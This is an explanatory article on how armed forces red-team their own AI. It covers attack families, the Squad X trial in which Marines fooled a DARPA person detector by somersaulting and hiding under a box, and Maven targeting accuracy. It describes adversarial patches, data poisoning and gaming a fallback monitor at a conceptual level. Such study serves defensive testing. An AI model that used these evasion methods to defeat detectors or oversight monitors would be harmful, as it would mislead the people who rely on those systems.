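# How armed forces red-team their own AI in exercises and test programs

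## What it means for a military to attack its own AI

In military AI red teaming, armed forces attack their own AI-enabled systems under controlled conditions to find weaknesses before an enemy does. They use AI to find vehicles in drone video, drive robots across rough ground and draft text for staff officers and clinicians. The attacks range from soldiers hiding behind branches to engineers computing a pattern that, when printed, makes a vision model miss a truck. Most of the public evidence is American, and it is patchy. Officials often describe an exercise without giving counts, and detailed results often stay unpublished.

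### Red teams, blue teams and opposing forces

A red team is a group from one's own side that plays the enemy and attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The blue team builds, operates or defends that system. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that the red team is authorized to attack and that its purpose is to improve the defense by showing what a successful attack does and what works against it. The entry also describes a neutral white team that referees.

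An opposing force, or OPFOR, is a unit that plays the enemy in a military exercise. The role overlaps with a red team's, but an OPFOR's usual job is to give another unit a hard fight. It may fool that unit's AI along the way without anyone recording how or how often.

The system under test is the whole AI-enabled system that the red team attacks, including its sensors, data links, model and operators. The scope is wider in the Pentagon's operational cybersecurity tests. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and a representative environment, which can include the help desk, training and any other system that exchanges data with the one under test.

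In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the use of red and blue for opposing teams to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its enemy. By the 1960s, the US military was formally using the term "red team" for groups that modeled Soviet behavior, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The term later took on a looser meaning as well, and in 2003 the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* counted devil's advocates as red teams.

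The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had teams attack classified systems. In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* still described the systematic stress-testing of real-world AI as having "only just begun". After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the term "AI red teaming" spread quickly and its meaning narrowed. Majumdar and colleagues complain that it now mostly means looking for flaws in a single generative model, with little attention to the people and systems around it.

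Publications from the two traditions reflect the split between them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the scanning and vulnerability analysis that cyber teams treat as routine. Military cyber teams publish little, so the real gap may be smaller. Still, a drone has both an AI model and a radio, and a team from only one tradition would test only one of them.

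### From scene to action

An imaginary reconnaissance drone looks for military trucks using aided target recognition, software that finds and labels possible targets in sensor data for a human to check. An attacker could interfere with the system at any stage.

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker could disturb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scene | A truck stands at a tree line | Hide the truck under nets, change its outline, set out decoys (objects or signals made to pass for real targets) |
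| Sensor | Color and thermal cameras turn light and heat into images | Dazzle the camera, lay smoke, mask the engine's heat or fake it elsewhere |
| Data link | A radio carries video, position and commands | Jam the link, fake the navigation signal, intercept or alter the traffic |
| Model | Software draws a box around the truck, with a label and a score | Put a computed pattern in view, corrupt the training data months earlier, steal the model |
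| Operator | A soldier checks the box against the picture and other reports | Flood the screen with false alarms, plant a report that agrees with the decoy |
| Action | A commander fires, sends a second drone or waits | Draw fire onto a decoy, delay the decision until the truck has gone |

The order of the model and the radio link can vary. If the model runs on board, the radio carries detections instead of raw video, so jamming cuts off the operator but leaves the model working.

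An attack that succeeds at one stage can fail at the next. A pattern painted on a truck may defeat a color camera but leave the truck's heat visible to a thermal camera. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs SABER, a program that mounts repeated attacks on robotic vehicles and drones. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told bidders that its red team would have to consider effects on several sensors. The operator may also catch the model's error, or may accept it out of too much trust in the machine. So a test of the model alone does not show whether the attack would have changed what the commander did.

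Safeguards can also create vulnerabilities. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a design in which a monitor checks whether the AI model is dependable for the current input and, if it isn't, switches to a simpler, steadier one. The guidebook warns that this design introduces new failure modes. An enemy who learned what triggers the monitor could presumably keep the system on the weaker model.

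### Four families of attack

DARPA (2025) sorts attacks into four families under the acronym PACE: physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare.

Physical attacks change what is in front of the sensor. Examples include camouflage, smoke and inflatable tanks, most of which are older than computers. They are cheap and require no knowledge of machine learning.

Adversarial machine learning exploits the way a model learns from data. Its best-known product is the adversarial example, an input deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. An adversarial patch is a printed version, with a pattern computed to make a vision model miss or mislabel an object. Such attacks on a finished model are called evasion. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker tampers with training data or with the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalog of these attacks (Vassilev, Oprea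 and colleagues, 2025), also lists the theft of information about the model or its training data.

Cyber attacks target an AI system's computers and networks, using the same routes as attacks on any other software. Electronic warfare means jamming, faking or intercepting radio, radar and navigation signals.

These types of attack overlap. A printed patch is a physical object designed through an adversarial computation, and an enemy who steals the model through a cyber intrusion can compute the next patch far more easily. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who managed SABER at its launch, said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine the methods. Sinha and colleagues make the related point that real attackers exploit the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI. A red team that tries only adversarial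 patterns may miss that a jammer would have worked.

The families also differ in what a defender can do afterwards. Programmers can often fix a software vulnerability with a small code change. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade with little progress toward a fix, so Sinha and colleagues advise building systems that stay safe when the model is fooled.

### Ordinary error, distribution shift and deception

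When the drone misses a truck, there are at least three possible reasons, and accounts of exercises often run them together.

The first is ordinary error. Any detector will miss some trucks, even on a clear day with no enemy around. Vassilev and colleagues leave inaccuracy out of their catalog of attacks because it occurs without an attacker.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. In a 2025 collection from the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jules Hurst gives the example of an image classifier that recognized vehicles driving on a road but made startling errors when they were overturned. Hurst's broader claim that algorithms cannot generalize has not held up well, but the example is still a valid warning about any model trained on tidier images than a battlefield provides. Snow, dust or an unfamiliar type of truck can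 cause the same kind of errors without anyone intending it.

Inputs can also be designed to deceive an AI. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, much research has examined natural degradation from shifting data, but attacks by someone who controls the input have had little testing under operational conditions.

Camouflage falls between the last two. It is meant to deceive, but branches over a truck may work simply because the training set had few trucks under branches. The Department of Defense guidebook lists enemy responses to friendly tactics among the causes of what it calls drift, the decline in a model's performance as its surroundings change. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Training on more pictures of trucks under branches will probably help the model recognize them, but it will do little against an enemy who computes a new pattern for each new version of the model.

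A tester can separate the causes with control runs. The first run flies past the bare truck to measure the ordinary miss rate. The second flies past the truck with a plain panel the same size as the patch, to measure how much of the effect comes from covering part of the truck. Only a further drop in detection with the computed pattern counts as evidence for the pattern. Without these control runs, a demonstration can show that the detector failed, but not whether the pattern caused the failure.

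### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model but can often submit inputs and read the outputs, which is called query access. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the design but not the trained parameters. For military purposes, black-box attacks with query access need to be distinguished from those without it, because an enemy can rarely submit thousands of test images to someone else's drone. The enemy can watch where the drone flies and what it attacks, but has to guess the rest.

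The meaning of a red-team result depends on how much access the team had. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the main reason to study white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access, is to test a system against the worst possible adversary and to judge its defenses. If a skilled team with full access fails to fool a model, that is fairly strong evidence of robustness. If the team succeeds, the model has a weakness, but an enemy with less access might not find it. Success by a team that can only observe the system is alarming because a real enemy could do the same. If such a team fails, that is little evidence of robustness, since the next team might be luckier or better informed.

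Most published attacks were developed under conditions that favor the attacker. DARPA notes that researchers have usually worked in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's internals, and that their findings may not carry over to real operations. To address this, SABER gives red teams different amounts of information about the system and compares the results.

Full-access tests can still be realistic, because an enemy may recover the model from a crashed drone's computer. An attacker can also train a stand-in model, compute a pattern that fools it, and hope the pattern also fools the real one.

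### Counting trucks

Suppose an opposing force parks 20 real trucks in a valley and sets out 10 decoys. The detector marks 24 objects as trucks. Of these, 16 are real trucks, 6 are decoys and 2 are sheds.

- Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are real targets: 16 of 24, or 67%.
- The decoy acceptance rate is the share of decoys reported as real targets: 6 of 10, or 60%.

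The first two are standard, and *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's manual for operational tests of AI, defines both. Its glossary has no measure for decoys. Precision is a poor substitute because it changes with the number of decoys, even when the detector stays the same. Without decoys, precision would rise to 16 of 18, or 89%. With 40 decoys and the same 60% taken for real, it would fall to 16 of 42, or 38%. A precision figure from an exercise is therefore hard to interpret without the number of decoys on the field.

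Accuracy alone can be misleading. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. Because attacks are rare, the model is almost perfectly accurate, but it is useless because it never warns of one. Raising recall also usually lowers precision. A detector set to report anything that looks faintly like a truck will find more trucks, but it will also mistake more sheds for trucks. Whether a missed truck or a false alarm is worse depends on whether a detection leads to a second look or a missile strike.

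Small samples also make test scores imprecise. Detecting 16 of 20 trucks would be compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 58% to 92%, even if the trucks were a random sample. Trucks in an exercise are not a random sample, because they are all in the same valley in the same afternoon light.

### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing happens while a system is being built, to find problems early enough to fix them. Operational testing has typical users use the system in realistic conditions, before or after fielding, to learn whether it works for the job.

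In development, the Department of Defense guidebook separates average from worst-case performance and argues that they may need different test methods. A conventional test plan samples a grid of conditions, say three altitudes and four kinds of weather, and assumes that performance changes smoothly between them. Machine-learning models violate that assumption because a tiny change in the input can flip the output. The guidebook therefore recommends sequential red teaming, in which each result guides the next attempt, to find failures that the grid would miss. Because this method deliberately searches for failures, its results don't show how often the system fails.

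The Department of Defense manual requires operational tests to evaluate the model together with the rest of the system and its human users. Testers must keep a dataset that the developers never see, with some examples from outside the range of the training data. Live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality, must include attacks by poisoning, evasion and two kinds of probing for information. The manual, as issued in December 2024, does not apply to generative AI such as chatbots.

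These requirements are weak evidence that anyone has run the tests. In 2025 DARPA still described the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as largely unknown. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also cautions that a component's technical scores in development may not reflect its performance in the field.

### Kinds of evidence

Public evidence about these tests comes in several forms, which support very different conclusions. A single field trial, such as the one in which eight Marines tried to slip past a DARPA person detector, can prove that a failure is possible but gives almost no indication of how often it happens. Accuracy counts from targeting exercises give a rate, but only for the targets, sensors and weather of that exercise. Force-on-force exercises add an opponent who adapts, which no dataset can supply, but the public evidence from them is often an officer's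 recollection.

Laboratory experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, but they usually give the attacker more access than an enemy would have. Instrumented field campaigns try to take similar measurements outside the laboratory by repeating attacks on real vehicles and recording what each part of the system did. They are expensive and rare. Crowdsourced probing, in which many people try to make a chatbot misbehave, produces hundreds of findings. A finding is one reported case of unwanted behavior, whatever its severity, so the total depends heavily on how many people took part and for how long. Institutional review deals with documents and authority more than measurement, and it covers who may halt a system and whether anyone repaired the flaw that a red team reported.

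## One field trial: eight Marines against a DARPA person detector

In a test described in *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023), eight Marines reached a robot whose software was supposed to spot approaching people. Two of them somersaulted toward it and two hid under a cardboard box. The account is an anecdote that Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who now helps run CNAS, got from Phil Root, the Army officer who managed the DARPA program behind the robot.

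That program, Squad X, was meant to give infantry on foot the kind of sensors and robots that vehicle and aircraft crews already had. DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies* lists autonomous threat detection among its aims, using equipment that could keep up with a squad walking and occasionally running. The detector in the trial was meant to warn a squad about people approaching it in a city.

### The trial

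Root told Scharre that people are harder to recognize than vehicles. A tank looks the same whether or not it is moving, but a person looks different when walking, standing, or carrying a weapon. The team therefore needed examples of people. A squad of Marines supplied them by walking around in front of the system for six days, according to *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a January 2023 article on the military news site Task and Purpose.

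On the seventh day, Root turned the test into a game. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who got close enough to touch it without being detected would win. Root said that none of the eight Marines were detected.

Two of the Marines somersaulted for 300 meters. Two others hid under the box as they approached, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another stripped a fir tree and walked behind the branches. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* quotes Root's recollection in the book that this man's smile was about all anyone could see of him.

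That makes five Marines. The accounts do not describe how the other three did it.

The retellings also disagree on small points. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), an article from Scharre's old university, gives the distance as 300 yards, not meters. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) credits the Marines with devising the game, although Root's own words suggest it was his idea. Neither difference changes the score, but the 300-meter figure is somewhat doubtful. At about two meters per forward roll, each man would have needed around 150 rolls. Marines could probably manage that, but Root may have been remembering the length of the whole approach rather than the distance they rolled.

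If the distance is right, it would matter. In slides from 2017, DARPA said it wanted Squad X prototypes to engage enemies in the line of sight at 300 meters or more, so a finished system would have had to detect the two men before they started to roll.

### When and where

No account gives the trial's date, and Business Insider called it unclear, but Root's career narrows it down. He joined DARPA in May 2017, according to *Philip Root*, a profile on The Org, a website of company staff listings. DARPA's own biography, also titled *Philip Root*, says he managed programs in its Tactical Technology Office until June 2019. If he was already running Squad X when he set the challenge, the trial took place between those two dates.

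The test seems more likely to have taken place early in that period, perhaps in 2017 or 2018. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to "an early prototype test". DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists plans for live experiments with individual Squad X technologies, including sensing, in fiscal years 2017 and 2018. By late 2018 the program had moved on to larger trials of whole systems. DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes the first, a week with Marine squads at Twentynine Palms, California.

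The location is less certain. Twentynine Palms is the obvious candidate because Marines tested Squad X equipment there again in early 2019, on a course that DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes as natural desert and mock city blocks. But a fir tree would be unusual on a desert base. The maker of the detector is also unknown. DARPA's *Squad X Core Technologies Takes First Steps toward Improving Capabilities* (2015) names nine organizations with first-phase contracts, including Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and the software company Kitware, but none of the accounts connects any of them to the robot in the traffic circle.

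### Why the detector missed them

The detector's design is not public, but such systems are generally trained by adjusting a model until it gives high scores to examples of people and low scores to everything else. If every person in the examples is upright and walking, the model can recognize nearly all of them by an upright outline and swinging legs, and nothing in the training pushes it to learn what a person looks like upside down. A Marine in mid-somersault has neither the outline nor the stride, so his score stays below the threshold for an alert.

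Scharre likewise explains that the AI had learned to detect humans walking, but not humans somersaulting, hiding in a box or disguised as a tree. In other words, the detector failed because of distribution shift. The Marines meant to deceive it, so their tricks count as a kind of camouflage, but they didn't do the calculations an engineer must do to make an adversarial patch. No account suggests that they knew how the model worked.

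The eight Marines probably came from the squad that had spent six days in front of the sensor. If so, they had an advantage over most real enemies because they knew exactly what the detector had and had not been shown. But even someone without that knowledge could guess that a person detector might miss someone who doesn't look like a person.

A different set of sensors might have done better. In *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, an article on Squad X tests at Twentynine Palms, Root later described to Stone a system that combined several kinds of evidence. The robots reported motion, a still image and any weapon they had seen, and used infrared to look into shadows. The team had also trained them to prioritize doors and windows. A somersaulting man is warm and moving, so infrared and motion sensing could in principle detect him. Anyone hidden by the box would be harder to detect, because cardboard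 blocks most of the heat that a thermal camera would pick up. A robot that reports every warm, moving object would also raise many false alarms over animals such as dogs. It isn't clear which of these sensors the early prototype had.

Scharre adds that a human would easily have seen through the tricks, which is surely true of a human who was looking. In aided target recognition, however, the operator mostly checks what the software has reported. The detector missed these Marines, so anyone glancing at a handheld screen during the game would have seen nothing to check. Human review is therefore better at catching false alarms than misses, unless the squad also keeps its own lookout. Root's game tested the detector without the squad it was supposed to protect, and members of that squad might well have heard the Marines giggling.

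### What zero in eight can support

One undetected pair of Marines would have been enough to prove that the detector could fail, and eight attempts give a rough limit on how often it would fail.

Suppose that the detector catches each disguised Marine with probability *p*, and that the eight tries are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance of catching nobody is then (1 − *p*)^8. An upper bound on *p* comes from finding the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

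(1 − *p*)^8 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the detection rate is about 31%, meaning that if the true rate were higher, a score of zero in eight would come up less than one time in twenty. A detector that caught half of all disguised Marines would score zero only once in 256 such games. One that caught a quarter of them would do so about one time in ten, so the result rules out a good detector but is consistent with either a poor or a useless one.

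The tricks were not equally hard to spot, but that alone does not spoil the calculation. With different detection rates for different Marines, the bound applies to their average. (For any given average, the chance of zero detections is highest when all the rates are equal, so unequal rates only make the bound more cautious.)

Independence is a bigger problem. The two men under the box were a single object as far as the sensor was concerned, and if it missed one it was bound to miss the other. WashU describes the somersaulters as a pair too, so they may have rolled side by side. Fewer independent tries mean a weaker bound:

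| What counts as one try | Independent tries | Upper bound on the detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each Marine | 8 | 31% |
| The pair under the box counts once | 7 | 35% |
| The somersaulting pair also counts once | 6 | 39% |
| The three undescribed Marines also count once | 4 | 53% |
| Only the three tricks that the accounts describe | 3 | 63% |

Even the last row may overstate what the trial shows. All eight Marines faced the same robot, apparently on the same day and running the same software. If glare blinded the camera, or someone had set the alert level too high, all the misses had the same cause. In the extreme case, the trial counts as only one observation and the upper bound rises to 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

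There is also a selection effect, because Scharre would probably not have put the trial in a book if the detector had caught six of the eight Marines, which would have made a much duller story. The formula is valid only if the score would have become public whatever it was.

### The missing comparison

None of the accounts includes the detection rate for Marines who simply walked up to the robot, which is the most useful missing number. The detector could presumably find them, since it had trained on people walking. Without that rate, a fault such as a loose camera cable could also explain why it detected none of the eight Marines.

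An extra hour in the traffic circle for a control run could have produced decent evidence that the disguises worked. Suppose eight more Marines had walked normally to the robot and it had detected only four of them. If disguise made no difference, the chance that all four detections would fall among the undisguised Marines is about 4%. If the robot had detected all eight, the corresponding chance would be less than one in 10,000. Both figures assume that the attempts were independent.

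The account also omits how often the robot raised an alert when nobody was there. Without that figure, readers can't judge whether the Marines' perfect record is partly due to a detector set to raise an alert only at high confidence.

None of the accounts cites a written test report or a second witness. The evidence looks broader than it is because Task and Purpose, Business Insider, HotHardware and WashU all retell the book, which relies on Root. Root is a good source because he ran the program and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing result, but he was also telling a funny story, probably some years later. The DARPA spokesperson linked the story to a real experiment but had not read the book and did not confirm the score.

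### Scharre's reading and DARPA's reply

Scharre thinks the trial shows that AI is brittle, meaning that it works well within the conditions it was built for and fails badly outside them. He held this view before the book, and Roth (2017), in *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, quotes him calling brittleness the fundamental problem with automation. The trial illustrates his argument well, but one prototype is weak evidence for a claim about automation in general. His point about war is stronger. He told Task and Purpose that the military works in an "inherently adversarial environment", where people will always adapt. An enemy who finds that somersaults fool a detector will keep doing them, so the military can't treat such failures as rare, as the maker of an ordinary product might.

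He also warns against "mistaking performance for competence". People see a machine do one task well and assume that it can do a closely related one. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Scharre gave the example of early self-driving cars. They kept to their lanes so well that drivers trusted them in general, until some of the cars hit concrete barriers and parked fire trucks. He said that brittleness is not a problem in itself if the people using a system know its limits.

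By that standard, Root's team did fairly well. Nothing in the accounts suggests that they had mistaken the detector's performance for competence. They had an early prototype, invited Marines to beat it, and learned within a day that six days of walking had not provided varied enough training data. They would have made the mistake Scharre describes if they had skipped the seventh day's test and sent the robot out with a squad.

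Scharre told Task and Purpose that the trial did not represent what AI could do in 2023, because the field was moving so fast. That is even more true now. A detector trained on a far wider range of pictures would probably recognize a man doing somersaults, and might well flag a box that crosses a road. It is harder to guess how it would do against Marines who had a week to study it.

DARPA's spokesperson told Business Insider that in the next experiment the team showed a detection ability that "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". This is plausible, since early prototypes usually improve, but the spokesperson gave no detection rate and didn't say whether the Marines had tried their tricks again, which a retest after a fix would require. The agency's 2018 and 2019 articles on Squad X give no detection rates either. The environment may have been more challenging because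 it had more buildings and people, and a detector could handle both and still miss the man behind the fir branches.

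## Accuracy counts from targeting exercises

The Squad X accounts leave out how often the detector found people who weren't hiding. Targeting exercises can supply that kind of number, because soldiers use software to find vehicles on a training range and usually nobody tries hard to fool it. A red team needs that number as a baseline.

The best-documented American case is Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina, has run since 2020. However, most of the numbers that officers have released measure speed rather than accuracy.

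### Maven before the exercises

Scarlet Dragon uses software from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to have computers search drone video for objects. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 history of the project, describes its first deployment, in Somalia. The software processed each frame of video separately, so the mark on an object flickered when the software detected it in one frame but not the next. It also marked everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it. After some adjustment, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

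Even so, more than half of Maven's detections at that stage were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book. That figure describes precision but not recall, the share of real targets that Maven detected. A detector that marks nearly everything will sometimes mark someone whom people have missed.

### What Scarlet Dragon timed

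In the first exercise, the corps took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, to complete a "digital target pass", in which soldiers find a target with the software and send it to a unit that can fire. Brigadier General John Cogbill told a conference that by August 2024 a pass took less than a minute (MeriTalk, 2024).

The fourth exercise, in October 2021, was the first that the corps publicized. The software searched satellite images of about 7,200 square kilometers between Virginia and Georgia, containing thousands of potential targets, according to Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* F-35 jets were supposed to drop two guided bombs on targets the software had selected. Bad weather prevented this, according to Army Times' *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets*.

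Officers did not answer the question in Defense One's headline. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who ran the corps's fire support, said an earlier experiment had set out to count targets found per hour, but that his team came to see decisions per hour as the right metric. Colonel Melissa Solsbury told Army Times that the time to move data from sensor to shooter had fallen by nearly 50% since the first event, but officials did not disclose the times. If she meant the same interval as Cogbill, a pass still took around six hours in late 2021, and nearly all of the eventual increase in speed came after the exercise that made the series known.

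The corps aims to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the series by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study also reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war.

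That would be a huge gain in efficiency, but a cell can raise its hourly count by approving whatever the software marks. Twenty people making 1,000 decisions an hour would have 72 seconds for each, if one person made each decision and did nothing else. Kraus relates that an officer in Manson's book describes agreeing with the algorithm as a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

### Soldiers at 84%, Maven at 60%

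The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024), a podcast based on Manson's reporting. Soldiers at the corps could correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Experts told Manson that the software's rate could drop to 30% if an image had snow or cloud cover, or if the software was searching for a new type of object.

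"Correctly identify a tank" most naturally means recall. It could also mean the share of already located vehicles that get the right label, which is an easier task. Neither is precision, so a detector could reach 60% and still overwhelm its users with false alarms.

The podcast doesn't give the number of images or make clear whether the soldiers and the software looked at the same ones. If the test had 25 tanks, the gap would be 21 against 15, which could be luck, but the same percentage gap with 500 tanks could not be.

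Other publications have also stated the figures too broadly. The podcast supports only a claim about tanks and one corps, no later than February 2024. *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, wrote in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* that Maven identified "objects" 60% of the time. In a 2026 article, Air Force Times described the 60% as overall accuracy, put the rate in bad conditions below 30%, and attributed both figures to Pentagon data.

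None of these figures covers soldiers and software working together, which is how the Army uses Maven. Suppose that both numbers are recall rates, and that whether the software misses a tank has no bearing on whether a soldier does. The result then depends on how they divide the work:

- If soldiers search every image themselves and also accept all of the software's correct marks, they miss only the tanks that both would miss. That is 0.16 × 0.40, or about 6%, so together they find about 94%.
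- If soldiers look only at what the software has marked, and recognize 84% of the real tanks among those marks, they find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50%. They would have done better without the software.

In practice, analysts and the AI would miss some of the same targets, because a tank under cloud is hard for both to spot. This would narrow the gap between the two results, but it would probably still be large. A claim that AI "helps" analysts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they also searched the unmarked parts of the image.

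People may not have had time to look at every image of a 7,200-square-kilometer area. Mark Munsell, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which now runs most of Maven, told Bloomberg that the software's biggest advantage was scale. Finding 60% of the tanks in a thousand images is more useful than finding 84% of the tanks in the hundred images that people have time to open. This is a good argument for using Maven even if the software never becomes as accurate as a soldier.

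### Snow, jungle and a different angle

Maven's drop to 30% looks like ordinary distribution shift. Much of the US military's imagery came from the Middle East, so the software had been trained on many images of vehicles on sand and few on snow. Manson said in an interview (Bateman and Manson 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*) that the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. The Americans had technology companies retrain the software overnight, partly on images of the Russian column heading for Kyiv. Kraus reports that the corps passed the Ukrainians 267 possible targets on its busiest day, but doesn't report how many were real.

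Accuracy depends on the background as well as the weather. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that some models that had succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The review doesn't define success. It also says the algorithms performed poorly on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

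A red team's baseline has to come from the same place, season and sensor as its attack. Suppose a detector finds 60% of tanks in the desert, and a red team on a snowy range covers its tanks with nets and gets the rate down to 25%. If the detector finds only 30% of uncovered tanks on the snowy range, the nets lowered the rate by five percentage points, which might be noise. Comparing the result with the desert figure would make the nets look very effective.

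An Air Force test shows how much a change of sensor can reduce a targeting algorithm's accuracy. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test in December 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the algorithm was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its accuracy at 90%.

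The detector's confidence worried Simpson more than its errors. A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of the reports it scores at 90% are right. An operator who trusted this detector would expect 10 mistakes in 100 reports and get 75. The usual safeguard of hiding reports below some confidence level would do little good if the wrong reports also scored high. Confidence scores also can't replace a measured baseline, because they can stay high while accuracy collapses.

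The case is limited evidence. Simpson gave a rough percentage without a count, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it's unclear which change lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times later wrote that the algorithm scored 25% "in real conditions", but the result came from a test of an experimental program.

Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on AI for finding targets. Better training data is harder for armed forces to collect than for makers of self-driving cars, who can easily photograph pedestrians from every side. Few people can photograph Russian or Chinese missiles that way, so researchers often train models on artificial images made from real ones.

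### Newer exercises, older percentages

All of these percentages are out of date. The Air Force's is five years old, and the corps has probably updated Maven several times since the 60% was measured. Cogbill said in 2024 that testers measured the algorithms against a 2020 baseline every 90 days and sent them back to the companies for rework. Some soldiers told Probasco that they saw performance fall as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Other operators switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. Probasco counts that as justified skepticism, and it is a better sign than any speed record because it shows that operators were checking the algorithms' accuracy.

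The corps should therefore have accuracy results from about 15 rounds of testing by August 2024, if testers kept to the schedule. MeriTalk's account of Cogbill's speech includes none of them. Probasco left technical details out of her study because Maven is an operational system. That is reasonable, since an enemy who knew the miss rate in snow could use it to decide when to move.

The corps held Scarlet Dragon 26-1 in December 2025. *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025) describes artillery crews loading a rocket launcher onto a transport plane while receiving target data through Maven, and air defense units using radar to track Apache helicopters and drones. The radar trial could have produced a good accuracy count, because the Army presumably knew where its own helicopters were, but the article, by an Army major, gives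 no detection rates. A warrant officer who took part liked the series because it was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom is useful for trying out ideas, but it makes results hard to compare between exercises.

Newer public numbers are again mostly about volume. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 a day afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026), which cites Manson. She told Bateman that the language models speed up the steps around finding targets in images but don't find the targets themselves, so the fivefold rise isn't evidence that detection improved. The increase may also make mistakes harder to catch, since Manson warns that people have less and less chance to cross-check.

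In 2026, Air Force Times was still quoting the 60% and 84% accuracy figures, using them to support a remark by Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. The comparison is loose because Maven's reported drop came from snow, cloud and unfamiliar objects, not camouflage.

Computer vision has improved a lot since 2024, and Maven's current recall for a tank on open sand is probably well above 60%. Progress on harder problems is less certain. Manson said in March 2026 that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the Pentagon's experimental drones, although the algorithms could sometimes recognize a Chinese destroyer.

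### The inflatable tank

In the first Scarlet Dragon exercise, soldiers and Marines used an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in commercial satellite images of open ground, and a Marine missile unit then hit it, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*.

Accounts of how the series began differ. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) quotes a Bloomberg story in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank on a summer evening in 2020. MeriTalk dates the first exercise to December of that year, while Shephard Media's *AUSA 2021* (2021) puts the start of the series in September. There may have been two events with different targets, or somebody may have misremembered.

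The corps was testing whether data could get from a satellite image to a launcher, so an inflatable tank was a sensible target. It was cheap and expendable, and the 743 minutes would presumably have been about the same with a steel tank.

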